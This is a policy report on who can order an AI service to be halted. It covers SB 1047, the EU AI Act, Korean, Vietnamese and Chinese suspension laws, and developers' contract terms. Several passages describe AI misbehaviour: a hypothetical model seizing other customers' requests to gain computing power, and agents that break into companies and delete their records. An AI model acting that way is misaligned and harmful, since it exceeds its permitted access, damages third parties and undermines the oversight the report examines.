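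The bill required the operator of a computing cluster to check the identity and intentions of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any of its resources that the customer was using to train or run models. This would have provided a second way to stop a model if the developer refused. But here too, the bill did not specify who could instruct the operator to carry out a shutdown.

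#### The penalties

The maximum penalties for developers depended on how much they had spent on computing power for training. These penalties applied to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. The first two rows below apply the formula to hypothetical models.

| Who breaks the law | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation |
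|---|---|---|
| Developer that spent $100 million on training | $10 million | $30 million |
| Developer that spent $1 billion on training | $100 million | $300 million |
| Operator of a computing cluster | $50,000 | $100,000, with a limit of $10 million for related violations |

Tying the penalty to training costs makes it easy to calculate, and richer developers generally face larger penalties, but the amount doesn't depend on the damage done. The bill mainly concerned "critical harms", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. For the developer in the first row, the penalty for a first violation would have been 2 per cent of that sum. The Attorney General could also have sought compensatory and punitive damages, which would have mattered much more after a serious incident. Cloud companies faced less financial risk, because a penalty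 of $50,000 is tiny compared with what they would earn from a customer spending over $100 million on computing power.

SB 1047 would also have voided contract clauses that made customers bear a developer's liability under the bill in return for access to the developer's products. Superfund law, by contrast, permits indemnities.

Two further duties would have helped with proof. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within seventy-two hours. They would also have had to take reasonable care to ensure that people could reliably trace a model's actions, and any critical harm that followed, back to the model. The tracing duty would have helped the thousand firms with suspicious traffic in their logs, even if their losses fell far short of $500 million.

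### The argument over the bill and the veto

Supporters wanted developers to prepare for catastrophes before releasing a model. The legislature's findings cited the risk that AI could help create weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. According to *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024), the bill would have let the Attorney General hold developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. There is a good practical case for requiring a shutdown capability before training begins, because a developer that waits until thousands of businesses depend on its model will find the work harder and have more reasons to put it off.

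Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. *Newsom vetos 'well-intentioned' AI safety bill* (Washington Examiner, 2024) quotes his further objection that the bill did not account for whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

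Newsom's objection about small models is strong. An agent doesn't have to be especially capable to delete records, and the cost of training a model is at best a rough guide to the damage it can do. His argument about where a model is used is weaker against the shutdown requirement. The developer of a general-purpose model can't know in advance whether a customer will use it to write advertisements or run a pumping station. A rule based only on where the model is used would mainly bind the customer, which can switch off its own program but not the model.

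*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024), a statement by groups that backed the bill, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development worldwide. It noted that 32 of the top 50 AI companies on a *Forbes* list were based in California, which helps explain why a state bill attracted so much attention.

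Parts of the bill survived in California's *SB 53*, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It revived a plan for a public computing cluster and required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it left out the shutdown requirement. Perez finds that other state AI laws likewise require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give no one the power to interrupt a running system. California's legislators took up a shutdown power again in 2026.

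### What companies could do voluntarily

A developer can halt its own service without being ordered to. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes how a developer might do so and why it might hesitate. It covers models that a developer keeps on servers it controls, and defines a "deployment correction" as any restriction the developer imposes after release. It sorts these into limits on users, frequency of use, capabilities and applications, plus shutdown, which can include destroying the model. Most resemble the measures described earlier, but one new measure is a list of approved users who keep access when everyone else loses it.

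A developer can combine these measures. SB 1047 required developers to prepare only for a full shutdown, but the list of approved users would often make a full shutdown much easier to accept. With the list, a developer could cut off ordinary customers at once and give a hospital time to move to an older model, conventional software or human staff.

The paper illustrates this with an imaginary incident. Shortly after one in the morning, a model begins giving customers answers unrelated to their questions. When complaints exceed 3 per cent of responses, an automatic rule cuts off everyone except essential users. By five o'clock the security team has found that the strange answers all concern biology, and suspects a hack. The chief executive is asleep, but the company has already set out in its response plan what the team leader can do alone, so the team leader shuts the model down for everyone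 that night. The team later discovers that the model itself was taking over other customers' requests to gain computing power.

O'Brien and colleagues also explain why a real company might not act so decisively. Shutting down a model breaks customers' products and damages the company's reputation. The company loses revenue during the outage, and some customers may move to a competitor for good. Customers may also sue if their contracts don't reserve the company's right to withdraw the model. The benefit is uncertain, because a less cautious rival may keep selling something similar, or a published model may soon match its capabilities.

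These pressures grow as more businesses depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it produced offensive output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many businesses to rely on it. These withdrawals are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do with a model that thousands of businesses use every day.

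O'Brien and colleagues propose mostly contractual remedies. They suggest that developers reserve the right to restrict a model and write exceptions into any guarantee of continuous service, so that they face less pressure to restore a dangerous model too soon. They also suggest that developers decide on refunds in advance. O'Brien and colleagues concede that such clauses protect the developer better than they protect everyone else. A customer may have agreed to keep a backup but never built one, in which case its users still lose the service.

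*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) discussed the same range of measures a year later and stressed that developers also need continuous monitoring and agreed thresholds for when to use those measures.

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made governments a broader promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a framework defining the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Several had published frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but others missed the deadline. Each company set its own threshold, as it would have under SB 1047. The bill would also have let the attorney general sue a company that ignored its protocol, but the Seoul commitments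 gave no attorney general that right.

### Who could order a halt, on what evidence, and who paid

At the end of 2025, a US regulator's power to halt an AI service still depended largely on whether the service fell within an older field of regulation. Even within one field, authorities could disagree. *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023) notes that the DMV shared jurisdiction over driverless cars with the California Public Utilities Commission, and asks the commission to reverse its approval of the cars' unlimited expansion. An agent that deleted a company's stock records might fall outside the powers of both the DMV and the Garante, since it might involve neither a vehicle nor personal data. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, began to close that gap in Europe. O'Brien and colleagues left the question of who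 should hold the authority, even within a single company, to future research.

The two cases also lacked a common standard of evidence. The Garante's president signed the ChatGPT order alone, on the ground that the matter was too urgent to convene the other members, who ratified it nine days later. Carlo Blengino, an Italian lawyer whose critique appears in a mailing-list reply by Benedetto (2023), objected that the order did not explain the urgency. He had a point, because the training and the missing age check were hardly new by then. The DMV took three weeks and could cite a specific collision, but it too relied on its own judgment that the risk was unreasonable. Neither case shows how much evidence an official would need to halt a service that thousands of businesses used for essential work.

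Those who lost out from a halt mostly bore the loss themselves. None of the Garante's nine conditions required OpenAI to compensate Italian customers for the weeks they lost, although the company said it would refund people who had bought a subscription in March. Penalties under SB 1047 would have gone into a state law-enforcement fund, and victims would have had to rely on damages or on their own lawsuits. The bill also had no safe harbour, so a developer that shut down a dangerous model could still have faced claims from its customers.

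O'Brien and colleagues raise one way to share that cost, borrowed from shipping. Shipowners insure one another against large losses through protection and indemnity clubs. AI developers could form a similar club to cover part of what a member loses by withdrawing a model. The club would need strict rules on membership and payment, since a developer that expects its competitors to cover its losses has less reason to test a model properly before releasing it.

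## 2024 to 2026: laws that allow or require an AI service to be suspended

The Garante and the California DMV had to rely on privacy law and driving permits. By October 2026, several laws written for AI also let officials halt a service or required companies to do so. In his survey of forty AI-governance instruments, Perez found binding stop requirements in seven: the EU's AI Act, two Korean statutes, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two sets of Chinese measures, and California's AI Transparency Act, which has a narrow rule on revoking licences. None of the seven specifies who may authorise a service to resume, or on what evidence.

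### How Perez counts

The forty instruments include statutes from the United States, Europe and Asia, international codes, technical standards, and companies' safety policies. A provision counts if it lets an authority order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or requires a developer to build in a way to halt. Perez also counts an order to end a breach of the law if a company might have to stop providing its system to comply.

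He leaves out measures against a single user, because the service continues for everyone else. He also leaves out general enforcement remedies, laws that ban a particular output such as a deepfake, and laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. These criteria exclude the ChatGPT order and the Cruise suspension, so the count of seven understates how many ways governments have to halt an AI service.

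The total of forty should also be read with care, because thirteen of the instruments are state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez counts separately although they deal with the same problem in much the same way. Each requires the company to disclose that the user is talking to a machine and to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but none requires it to end the conversation. If these laws were counted as one instrument, the total would be twenty-eight, and the seven instruments with a binding stop requirement would make up a quarter of it. About ten others are voluntary, so they could not have contained a binding requirement. The list of seven is therefore more useful than the ratio.

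Some of the voluntary documents cover systems already in use. The AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental body, recommend mechanisms for safely overriding or decommissioning a system, and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, recommends ways to deactivate one. Leading developers' own safety frameworks focus on unreleased models. If a risk is unacceptable, Google DeepMind's framework calls for withholding the model from release, and OpenAI's calls for halting further development. Perez finds nothing in either about stopping a model that customers already use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover released models, but they require disclosure rather than a halt. Developers must disclose an incident within twenty-four hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

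### The duties of companies under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's first stopping duty applies to the design of "high-risk" systems, a category that depends largely on use and includes tools for screening job applicants and scoring credit. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider must design the system so that a human overseer can interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and halt it in a safe state. The provider must also assess the oversight measures in the technical documentation and explain them in the instructions for use. The business customer then assigns the overseer.

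The Act does not define a safe state. Almost any halt is safe for a tool that ranks job applications, but whether it is safe to halt an agent halfway through a payment depends on what the overseer stops and in what order. Perez finds no guidance on this in any of the instruments.

Once a high-risk system is in use, Article 20(1) requires the provider to act immediately if it has reason to consider that the system does not conform to the Act. The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and inform its distributors and business customers. A system that meets every requirement but still causes harm does not trigger this duty.

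Under Article 26(5), the customer, or deployer, must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If it has reason to consider that using the system even as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its own use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. Perez objects that the deployer has no independent means of finding such risks, since the provider writes the instructions. A deployer that suspends its use has no say in whether the system keeps running for other customers.

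Under Article 25, a business that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes its provider in place of the original provider. The original provider must still cooperate and give reasonable technical access, but the Act connects these duties mainly with assessing whether the system complies. A small software firm could therefore be legally required to disable a system that only the original developer can shut off.

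The Act connects these companies mainly by requiring notifications. A provider has up to fifteen days to report a serious incident to the authority, ten if someone has died, and two in certain urgent cases. The Act does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

Most of this is not yet enforceable. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026), postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Even then, agents that answer complaints and pay invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so neither the developer nor its customers in the earlier example would have a duty to halt the agents under these articles.

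### What national authorities can order

National market-surveillance authorities police products on sale in the EU, and the AI Act extends their work to AI systems. *Article 79* of the Act contains the main procedure. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must evaluate whether it complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within fifteen working days at most, or sooner where other EU product law sets a shorter limit.

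If the operator fails to act, the authority can restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system. It must notify the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object, or thirty days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must also restrict the system.

Articles 82 and 83 can apply even if the system itself meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 82, an authority that finds a risk in a compliant high-risk system must require the operator to remove the risk. Under Article 83, the authority can have a system withdrawn or recalled if formal failures, such as missing technical documentation, persist. That documentation must assess the stop function, so a provider that never documented one could lose access to the market.

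The authorities have had these powers since 2 August 2026 but can use them in few cases for now. A recital to the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), limits the Article 79 procedure to high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that breach the transparency rules and present a risk. Until the high-risk requirements apply, an authority will probably have to find a prohibited practice or a transparency failure before it can use the procedure.

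#### Is there a gap between the stop button and the authorities' powers?

Perez argues that the Act provides for stopping an AI system at two levels that are barely connected. A company's own overseer can interrupt a running system. Public authorities may not use the stop function, but they decide whether the system may be on the market.

The Act's definition of recall narrows this gap. Under Article 3(16), recall includes disabling a system that business customers already have, so an authority that orders a recall can make the provider cut those customers off without needing access to the stop button. Perez acknowledges in a note that this definition extends the authorities' powers to running systems.

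The more serious gap is in speed. The authority must evaluate the system before it can order a recall, and Article 79 sets no time limit for the evaluation. Agents that delete records could do most of their damage before the evaluation is finished. The authority can then give the operator at most fifteen working days to comply, and in principle as little as an hour, but it can impose its own measures only after the operator has missed that deadline.

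The authority may also have no one else it can order to act. The Act's definition of an operator includes providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, but not cloud companies that only rent out machines. If the developer ignores a recall order, these articles give the authority no clear way to order the host to cut it off.

The definition of recall fits consumer services less well because it covers systems supplied to deployers, and someone who uses a chatbot for personal purposes is not a deployer. An authority could still ban the provider from offering the chatbot in its country, which should have much the same effect as a recall if the service is hosted.

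### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The model in the example can be used for many tasks, so it comes under separate rules for general-purpose models. Only the European Commission enforces these rules, although *Article 88* allows national authorities to ask it to act. Under *Article 93*, which the Omnibus left unchanged, the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

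Perez notes that under Article 101 the Commission may fine a provider that fails to comply with such a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

This is the EU power that best fits the forty accounts, because it applies to the model whether or not the agents count as high-risk. The Commission can also restrict the model's availability, which is milder than a complete withdrawal. It could perhaps have the developer cut off certain customers, though the article does not specify how narrow a restriction may be.

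Article 93 sets an oddly low threshold for the Commission's strongest measures. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a model's risks only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. To restrict, withdraw or recall the model, it need only find the measure "necessary and appropriate". A developer would surely argue that a recall needs at least as much evidence as a demand for better safeguards. The developer would also have procedural rights under the EU's general market-surveillance regulation.

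The article sets no deadline for compliance and no conditions for resuming a service. It lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. These talks could work much like the Garante's negotiations with OpenAI, except that they would take place before a halt.

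The wording also raises a technical problem, because Article 3(16) defines the recall of an AI system, while Article 93 concerns the recall of a model, which is one component of a system under the Act. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in the definition of a serious incident, which legislators wrote for systems and did not adapt when they added rules for models. A court would probably give "recall" the same meaning for models and systems, but a provider facing a €600 million fine has good reason to contest that reading.

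#### The AI Office's new powers

According to Digital Policy Alert, the AI Office also gained exclusive powers over certain AI systems on 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, these include systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own provider, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. They also include AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the AI Office has the powers of a national market-surveillance authority. It must notify a country's national authority before ordering a ban, withdrawal or recall there.

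The changes make it harder to tell which authority should act. If the developer built the harmful agents itself, the AI Office would supervise both the agents and the model. If business customers built them, national authorities would supervise the agents, while the AI Office would supervise the model. A national authority that cannot get the information it needs about the model can ask the AI Office, which has up to thirty days to supply it. If a national authority suspects a breach by a system under the AI Office's control, it might wait up to four months to hear whether the AI Office will act.

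The Omnibus also introduced a cost-recovery rule. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the AI Office may reclaim the full cost of supervision and enforcement, including staff and technical resources, from an operator that does not comply. Unlike Superfund, the article gives outside firms no right to recover what they spend investigating an attack or repairing their systems.

Under Article 75c, the AI Office must send an operator its preliminary findings and explain the measures it is considering before it finds that the operator has broken the rules. The operator therefore has a chance to respond, but this step also makes the procedure poorly suited to halting a service within the hour.

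### The Code of Practice and enforcement since August 2026

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Under Measure 4.2, a developer that signs the Code's safety chapter promises to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable. These risks include people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model.

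The developer itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, much as it would have set its own shutdown conditions under SB 1047. The promise may still carry some legal weight. LawAI reports that the Commission plans to focus enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and Perez notes that the Commission must consider commitments under the Code when setting a fine.

The Commission needs to learn of an incident before it can act on the model. OpenAI told the AI Office that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but did not report a May incident involving the Ruby software registry. LawAI attributes the difference at least partly to uncertainty about what developers must report. The Act's definition of a reportable incident includes serious harm to property, which appears to mean physical property, so it may not cover deleted records. Commission guidelines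 add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind the courts.

Outsiders can also report problems directly. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes an online tool for complaints about AI systems that only the AI Office supervises. Perez notes that the Act only requires an authority to take such a complaint into account. Neither the complaint routes nor OpenAI's report is an order to halt a service, so neither shows how quickly the Commission would use Article 93.

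### Korea's emergency shutdown

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has provided for an "emergency shutdown" since June 2020. Under Article 60, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user of technology covered by the Act to activate the shutdown if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse.

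The trigger is unusually clear and does not depend on the company's judgment or on a breach of the law. But it would not cover agents that only delete business records. The exception for good cause is also a weakness, because a company can refuse first and argue later, even though the danger is imminent by definition.

Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency because it is spread across the whole central government, with no institution to coordinate its use. A company might receive conflicting requests from two agencies, or a request from an agency that knows little about AI. The company might also have no shutdown function to activate, since the science and technology minister can only recommend that companies build one. In a separate study of recorded incidents, Perez found that a technical means of stopping the system was usually what was missing in cases of physical harm.

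The newer Framework Act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to manage risks, monitor and respond to safety accidents, and provide human oversight of high-impact AI. If an investigation finds a breach of the Act, the minister may order the company to stop or correct the breach, and a company that disobeys faces an administrative fine. Perez counts this as a stop requirement because a company might have to withdraw its system until it complies. The Act does not require a shutdown function, but it provides for funding research into one.

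### Vietnam's suspension powers

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence has been in force since 1 March 2026. If a serious incident occurs, Article 12 requires developers and providers to promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help to resolve it. The responsible state agencies can require a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment "when necessary".

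The agencies can act without first giving the company a chance to correct the problem, which an EU authority must usually do under Article 79. After a serious incident, the law leaves much to the agencies' judgment, which helps them act quickly but makes their orders harder for a company to predict.

Vietnam temporarily has a broader preventive power over old systems than Article 12 gives it over new ones. Article 35 gives systems that were already running when the law took effect until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. During this period, the authority can have such a system suspended or terminated if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

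### China's service suspensions

China's 2023 measures on generative AI mainly concern illegal content. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers such content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem by means such as further training, and report it. Under Article 21, regulators can issue warnings, circulate criticism or order corrections where other laws do not already set a penalty. If the provider refuses to make the corrections or the circumstances are serious, regulators are to order it to suspend the whole service.

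Article 20 directs the state internet authority to have other bodies use technical and other necessary measures against services offered from outside mainland China. The articles Italy used against DeepSeek contain no such provision. Blocking a foreign service protects only people inside the country, and the model keeps running elsewhere.

A second set of measures, on AI services that imitate human interaction, took effect on 15 July 2026. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit functions or stop the service, and must store the relevant records. According to Perez, this record-keeping duty is the only provision in the laws in force that addresses what a company must preserve after a halt, and it does so only partly. Outside firms may also need these records to prove which agents broke into their systems.

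The 2026 measures also require providers to plan for the end of a service and to notify users before ending it. If a provider breaks the rules, regulators may require it to suspend new registrations or other services. They must order it to stop the service if it refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. App stores must reject or remove an offending app, which gives regulators some control even if the provider doesn't cooperate. Losing the service would matter far more to a large company than the fines, which are at most 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation harms people's lives or health.

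### The powers compared

The table covers orders by public authorities. The last three columns describe only the articles that create each power, and other laws may add penalties or compensation.

| Law | Who orders | Trigger | Target | Deadline | Penalty | Resumption | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Risk and a breach of the Act | AI system | At most 15 working days | Authority imposes the ban or recall itself | No procedure | None |
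| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | General-purpose model | None fixed | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million under Article 101 | No procedure | None |
| Korea, Intelligent Informatization Act | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Technology and services | None fixed | None stated | No procedure | None stated |
| Korea, AI Act | Science and technology minister | Breach found by investigation | Company's conduct, including supply of a system | None stated | Administrative fine | Implied once the breach ends | None stated |
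| Vietnam, Article 12 | Responsible state agency | Serious incident | AI system | None fixed for the agency's order | None stated | No procedure, though the agency can order reassessment | None stated |
| China, 2023 measures | Relevant regulators | Refusal to correct a breach, or serious circumstances | Service | Regulator sets the time for corrections | Warnings and penalties under other laws | Implied once the breach ends | None stated |
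| China, 2026 measures | Relevant regulators | Refusal to correct a breach, or serious circumstances | Service | Regulator sets the time for corrections | Up to 200,000 yuan | No procedure | None stated |

A company ordered to suspend a service because of a breach can correct the breach and ask to resume. It is less clear how a suspension might end when the order responds to a danger. A Korean company that shuts down a system to protect lives has no list of conditions to meet before restarting it, and neither does a Vietnamese company whose system has caused a serious incident. Officials could include such a list in the order, as the Garante eventually did for OpenAI, but these laws do not require them to.

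The suspension articles also include no safe harbour for a company that obeys, so its customers may still sue unless their contracts or another law prevents it. Korean, Vietnamese or Chinese liability law may separately give victims a claim. In the EU, customers and outside firms cannot recover their losses under the suspension articles and have to rely mainly on contracts or national liability law. The EU's Product Liability Directive would not help businesses, because it compensates only individuals. If the developer had built the harmful agents itself and broken the AI Act, the AI Office could bill it for the investigation, but the twenty firms whose records the agents deleted would still have to sue.

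## Contract terms: when a developer or cloud host tells a customer to stop

Most business customers accept the developer's standard terms, which leave the customer with most of the loss from a halt. These terms give the developer broad rights to suspend the service but rarely a duty to do so.

### When a developer or host may suspend a customer

Clause I.3 of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allows Anthropic to suspend some or all of a customer's access if it reasonably believes that its services are at risk or under attack, that the customer or its users are breaking the law or the usage policy, or that the law prohibits it from providing the service. The last of these grounds would cover a government order like the one of June 2026. Anthropic may also suspend access if serving the customer would become materially more expensive, or if one of its suppliers cuts it off.

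OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 lets OpenAI limit or suspend access if the law requires it, if the customer violates the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or if this is necessary to prevent or end a "Security Emergency" (clause 8.2). Clause 17 defines a Security Emergency as use of the service that could reasonably result in a security risk, a credible risk of harm, an infringement of rights, or liability, including for a third party. *OpenAI Business Terms* by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that a revised agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. It lists three similar grounds for suspension in the revised text and quotes the same wording on fees and excluded damages.

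In the earlier example, OpenAI could suspend the forty accounts on a credible report, because a risk to an outsider is enough. Anthropic's clause mentions risks to its own services but not to outsiders, so Anthropic would have to believe that each customer was violating the law or the usage policy. A customer whose agent broke into another company's system on an innocent instruction might dispute that it was violating either. It would gain little by winning, since clause L.3 excludes lost profits and caps other damages at twelve months' fees.

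Cloud hosts have similar rights. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, may suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" under clause 4 of its agreement, as quoted by ConductAtlas. The grounds include use that could harm AWS's systems or other customers' content, or expose a third party to liability. Google Cloud widened its own grounds for suspension in a change that ConductAtlas detected on 3 September 2026 (*Google Cloud Terms*, 2026). Google may now also bill a customer for a full month's usage if it finds that the customer has dealt dishonestly or tried to avoid fees.

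A suspension can therefore pass from host to developer to customer. If a host cuts off Anthropic, clause I.3 lets Anthropic cut off its customers, and it owes them nothing for their lost business. Large developers probably negotiate their own hosting contracts, so a host's standard terms may not apply to them, but a small customer has no negotiated contract to protect it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 text | AWS |
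|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of suspension | Reasonable efforts to give written notice (I.3.b) | Reasonable efforts to warn beforehand, but OpenAI may act without notice (8.2) | Suspension takes effect on notice (4) |
| Refund or credit | No liability for losses from a suspension (I.3.b) | Fees non-refundable, with exceptions (6.1) | No service credits during a suspension |
| Supplier indemnifies customer for | Intellectual property claims (K.1) | Intellectual property claims (13.1) | Intellectual property claims |
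| Customer indemnifies supplier for | Claims related to its inputs or prohibited use (K.2) | Claims related to prohibited use, its applications, inputs or outputs (13.2) | Claims from its own or its users' use (7.1) |
| Liability cap | Twelve months' fees (L.3) | Twelve months' fees (14.2) | Twelve months' fees for the service at issue (9) |

The AWS entries on indemnities and the cap are based on ConductAtlas' *AWS Customer Agreement*, and the entry on credits is based on its *No SLA credits during suspension period*. According to AWS's *Recent changes*, AWS last revised clauses 7.1 and 9 on 9 September 2025 to mention limits imposed by law.

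#### The customer's duty to stop

Neither developer's main agreement gives customers a general duty to stop when instructed. Clause 13.3 of the OpenAI agreement comes closest. It requires a customer to promptly obey reasonable instructions to replace, modify or stop using a service, but it covers only intellectual property claims. A customer could therefore have a clearer duty to stop when OpenAI fears a copyright suit than when the customer's AI agents are deleting other firms' records.

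Under clause 8.1, OpenAI may ask a customer to suspend an individual user and may suspend the user itself if the customer is slow to act. Otherwise the developer relies on its control of the model, which does not stop the customer's own program. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for the actions of OpenAI's agentic features and for overseeing them appropriately (clause 14). A customer that ignored a warning would probably breach clause 14, although the clause does not mention a duty to shut anything down.

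Anthropic (clause M.8) and OpenAI (clause 16.11) both require customers to comply with US trade restrictions, so a new restriction, such as an export rule, may also oblige a customer to cut off some of its own users.

### One suspension, step by step

Suppose one of the forty accounts belongs to a small firm whose agent pays suppliers' invoices. The firm pays OpenAI $120,000 a year, and the May 2025 terms apply.

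1. At 9:00 an outside company reports that an agent has entered its systems and deleted its stock records. OpenAI matches the activity to the customer's account.
2. At 9:20 OpenAI decides that this is a Security Emergency. Clause 8.2 requires reasonable efforts to keep the suspension narrow, so it leaves the model running for everyone else.
3. At 9:25 OpenAI emails the customer. Under clause 16.5 the notice counts as given when OpenAI sends it, whether or not anyone has read it. Anthropic's notices take effect only on receipt (M.1).
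4. At 9:26 OpenAI revokes the customer's API key, the credential that its program uses to reach the model. New requests fail, but the program keeps retrying, and payments it has already submitted go through.
5. At 10:00 an employee reads the email, shuts down the program and cancels the remaining commands.
6. Staff pay the urgent invoices by hand while the customer sets up a replacement model. OpenAI restores access six days later, after verifying that the customer has fixed the problem.

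The customer's program stops thirty-four minutes after the revocation. A better clause would require the customer to name someone who can act on a revocation email at any hour, to stop the program in a safe order, and to confirm that it has stopped.

The losses in this example would fall as follows.

| Loss | Amount | Who bears it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra staff and replacement model | $15,000 | Customer | Clause 8.2 permits the suspension, so OpenAI has breached nothing |
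| Customer's lost business | $60,000 | Customer | The same, and clause 14.1 generally excludes lost profits |
| Six days of usage fees | About $2,000 | OpenAI | The customer makes no requests |
| Deleted records, if nobody proves a claim | $2 million | Outside company | It has no contract with either firm |
| Deleted records, if the outside company wins against the customer | $2 million | Customer | OpenAI's indemnity covers only intellectual property |
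| Deleted records, if the outside company wins against OpenAI | $2 million | OpenAI, which can then claim on the customer | Clause 13.2 |

The procedure for restoring service is written for problems that the customer caused and can fix, so the customer can only wait if the fault is in the model. Anthropic's equivalent is more flexible, since Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to resume service once the event that caused the suspension "is cured, where curable", without specifying who must cure it.

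When a government orders a halt, the force majeure clause applies, which excuses a party from performing when something outside its control prevents it. Anthropic's version (M.10) is a single general sentence. OpenAI's clause 16.9 expressly includes "governmental action" but does not excuse payments. ConductAtlas quotes the same exception for payments from the 2026 agreement. A customer that pays only for what it uses would lose little under this exception. A customer that had committed to spend $1 million a year might have to argue that it owed nothing for the months when the government had shut the model down. The agreement makes such commitments non-cancellable unless the law or the agreement itself provides otherwise.

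OpenAI's *Service credit terms* also put prepaid credit at some risk, because they let the company suspend or terminate a customer's balance in line with the agreement and the law. Customers of both developers must generally take disputes to arbitration and cannot bring class actions. When a halt costs thousands of customers a few thousand dollars each, most will find a claim isn't worth making.

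### Why an injured outsider can't sue on the contract

A contract normally binds and benefits only the parties to it. The law makes an exception when the parties intended to benefit someone else, but clause 16.10 of OpenAI's agreement gives third parties no rights under it. The company whose stock records disappeared therefore cannot sue OpenAI under the agreement for failing to suspend the customer. Even without clause 16.10, the suspension clause would give the company little help, because it says that OpenAI "may" suspend a customer in an emergency and does not promise that it will.

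By the same principle, the $120,000 liability cap limits only what OpenAI and its customer owe each other. If the outside company can prove negligence or another claim under general law, it can seek the full $2 million from OpenAI, the customer or both.

This gives the outside company good reason to sue the richer party. If it wins $2 million from OpenAI and the customer has only $500,000, the indemnity can bankrupt the customer and still leave OpenAI to pay the other $1.5 million. So the developer still has an incentive to halt a dangerous service, though the contract weakens that incentive whenever the customer has money or insurance.

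### Do developers push liability onto smaller firms?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks and has drafted a model liability bill, claims that developers push liability onto smaller firms. OpenAI's clauses largely support this. Clause 13.2 makes a customer cover claims related to its applications or its "Customer Content", which includes both the customer's input and the model's output. The customer may therefore have to reimburse OpenAI for a claim about output such as a command to delete someone's records, even if the customer never asked for the command and cannot inspect the model. Clause 13.2 has no exception for OpenAI's own negligence, but Californian courts generally want clear wording before they make one party pay for another's active negligence.

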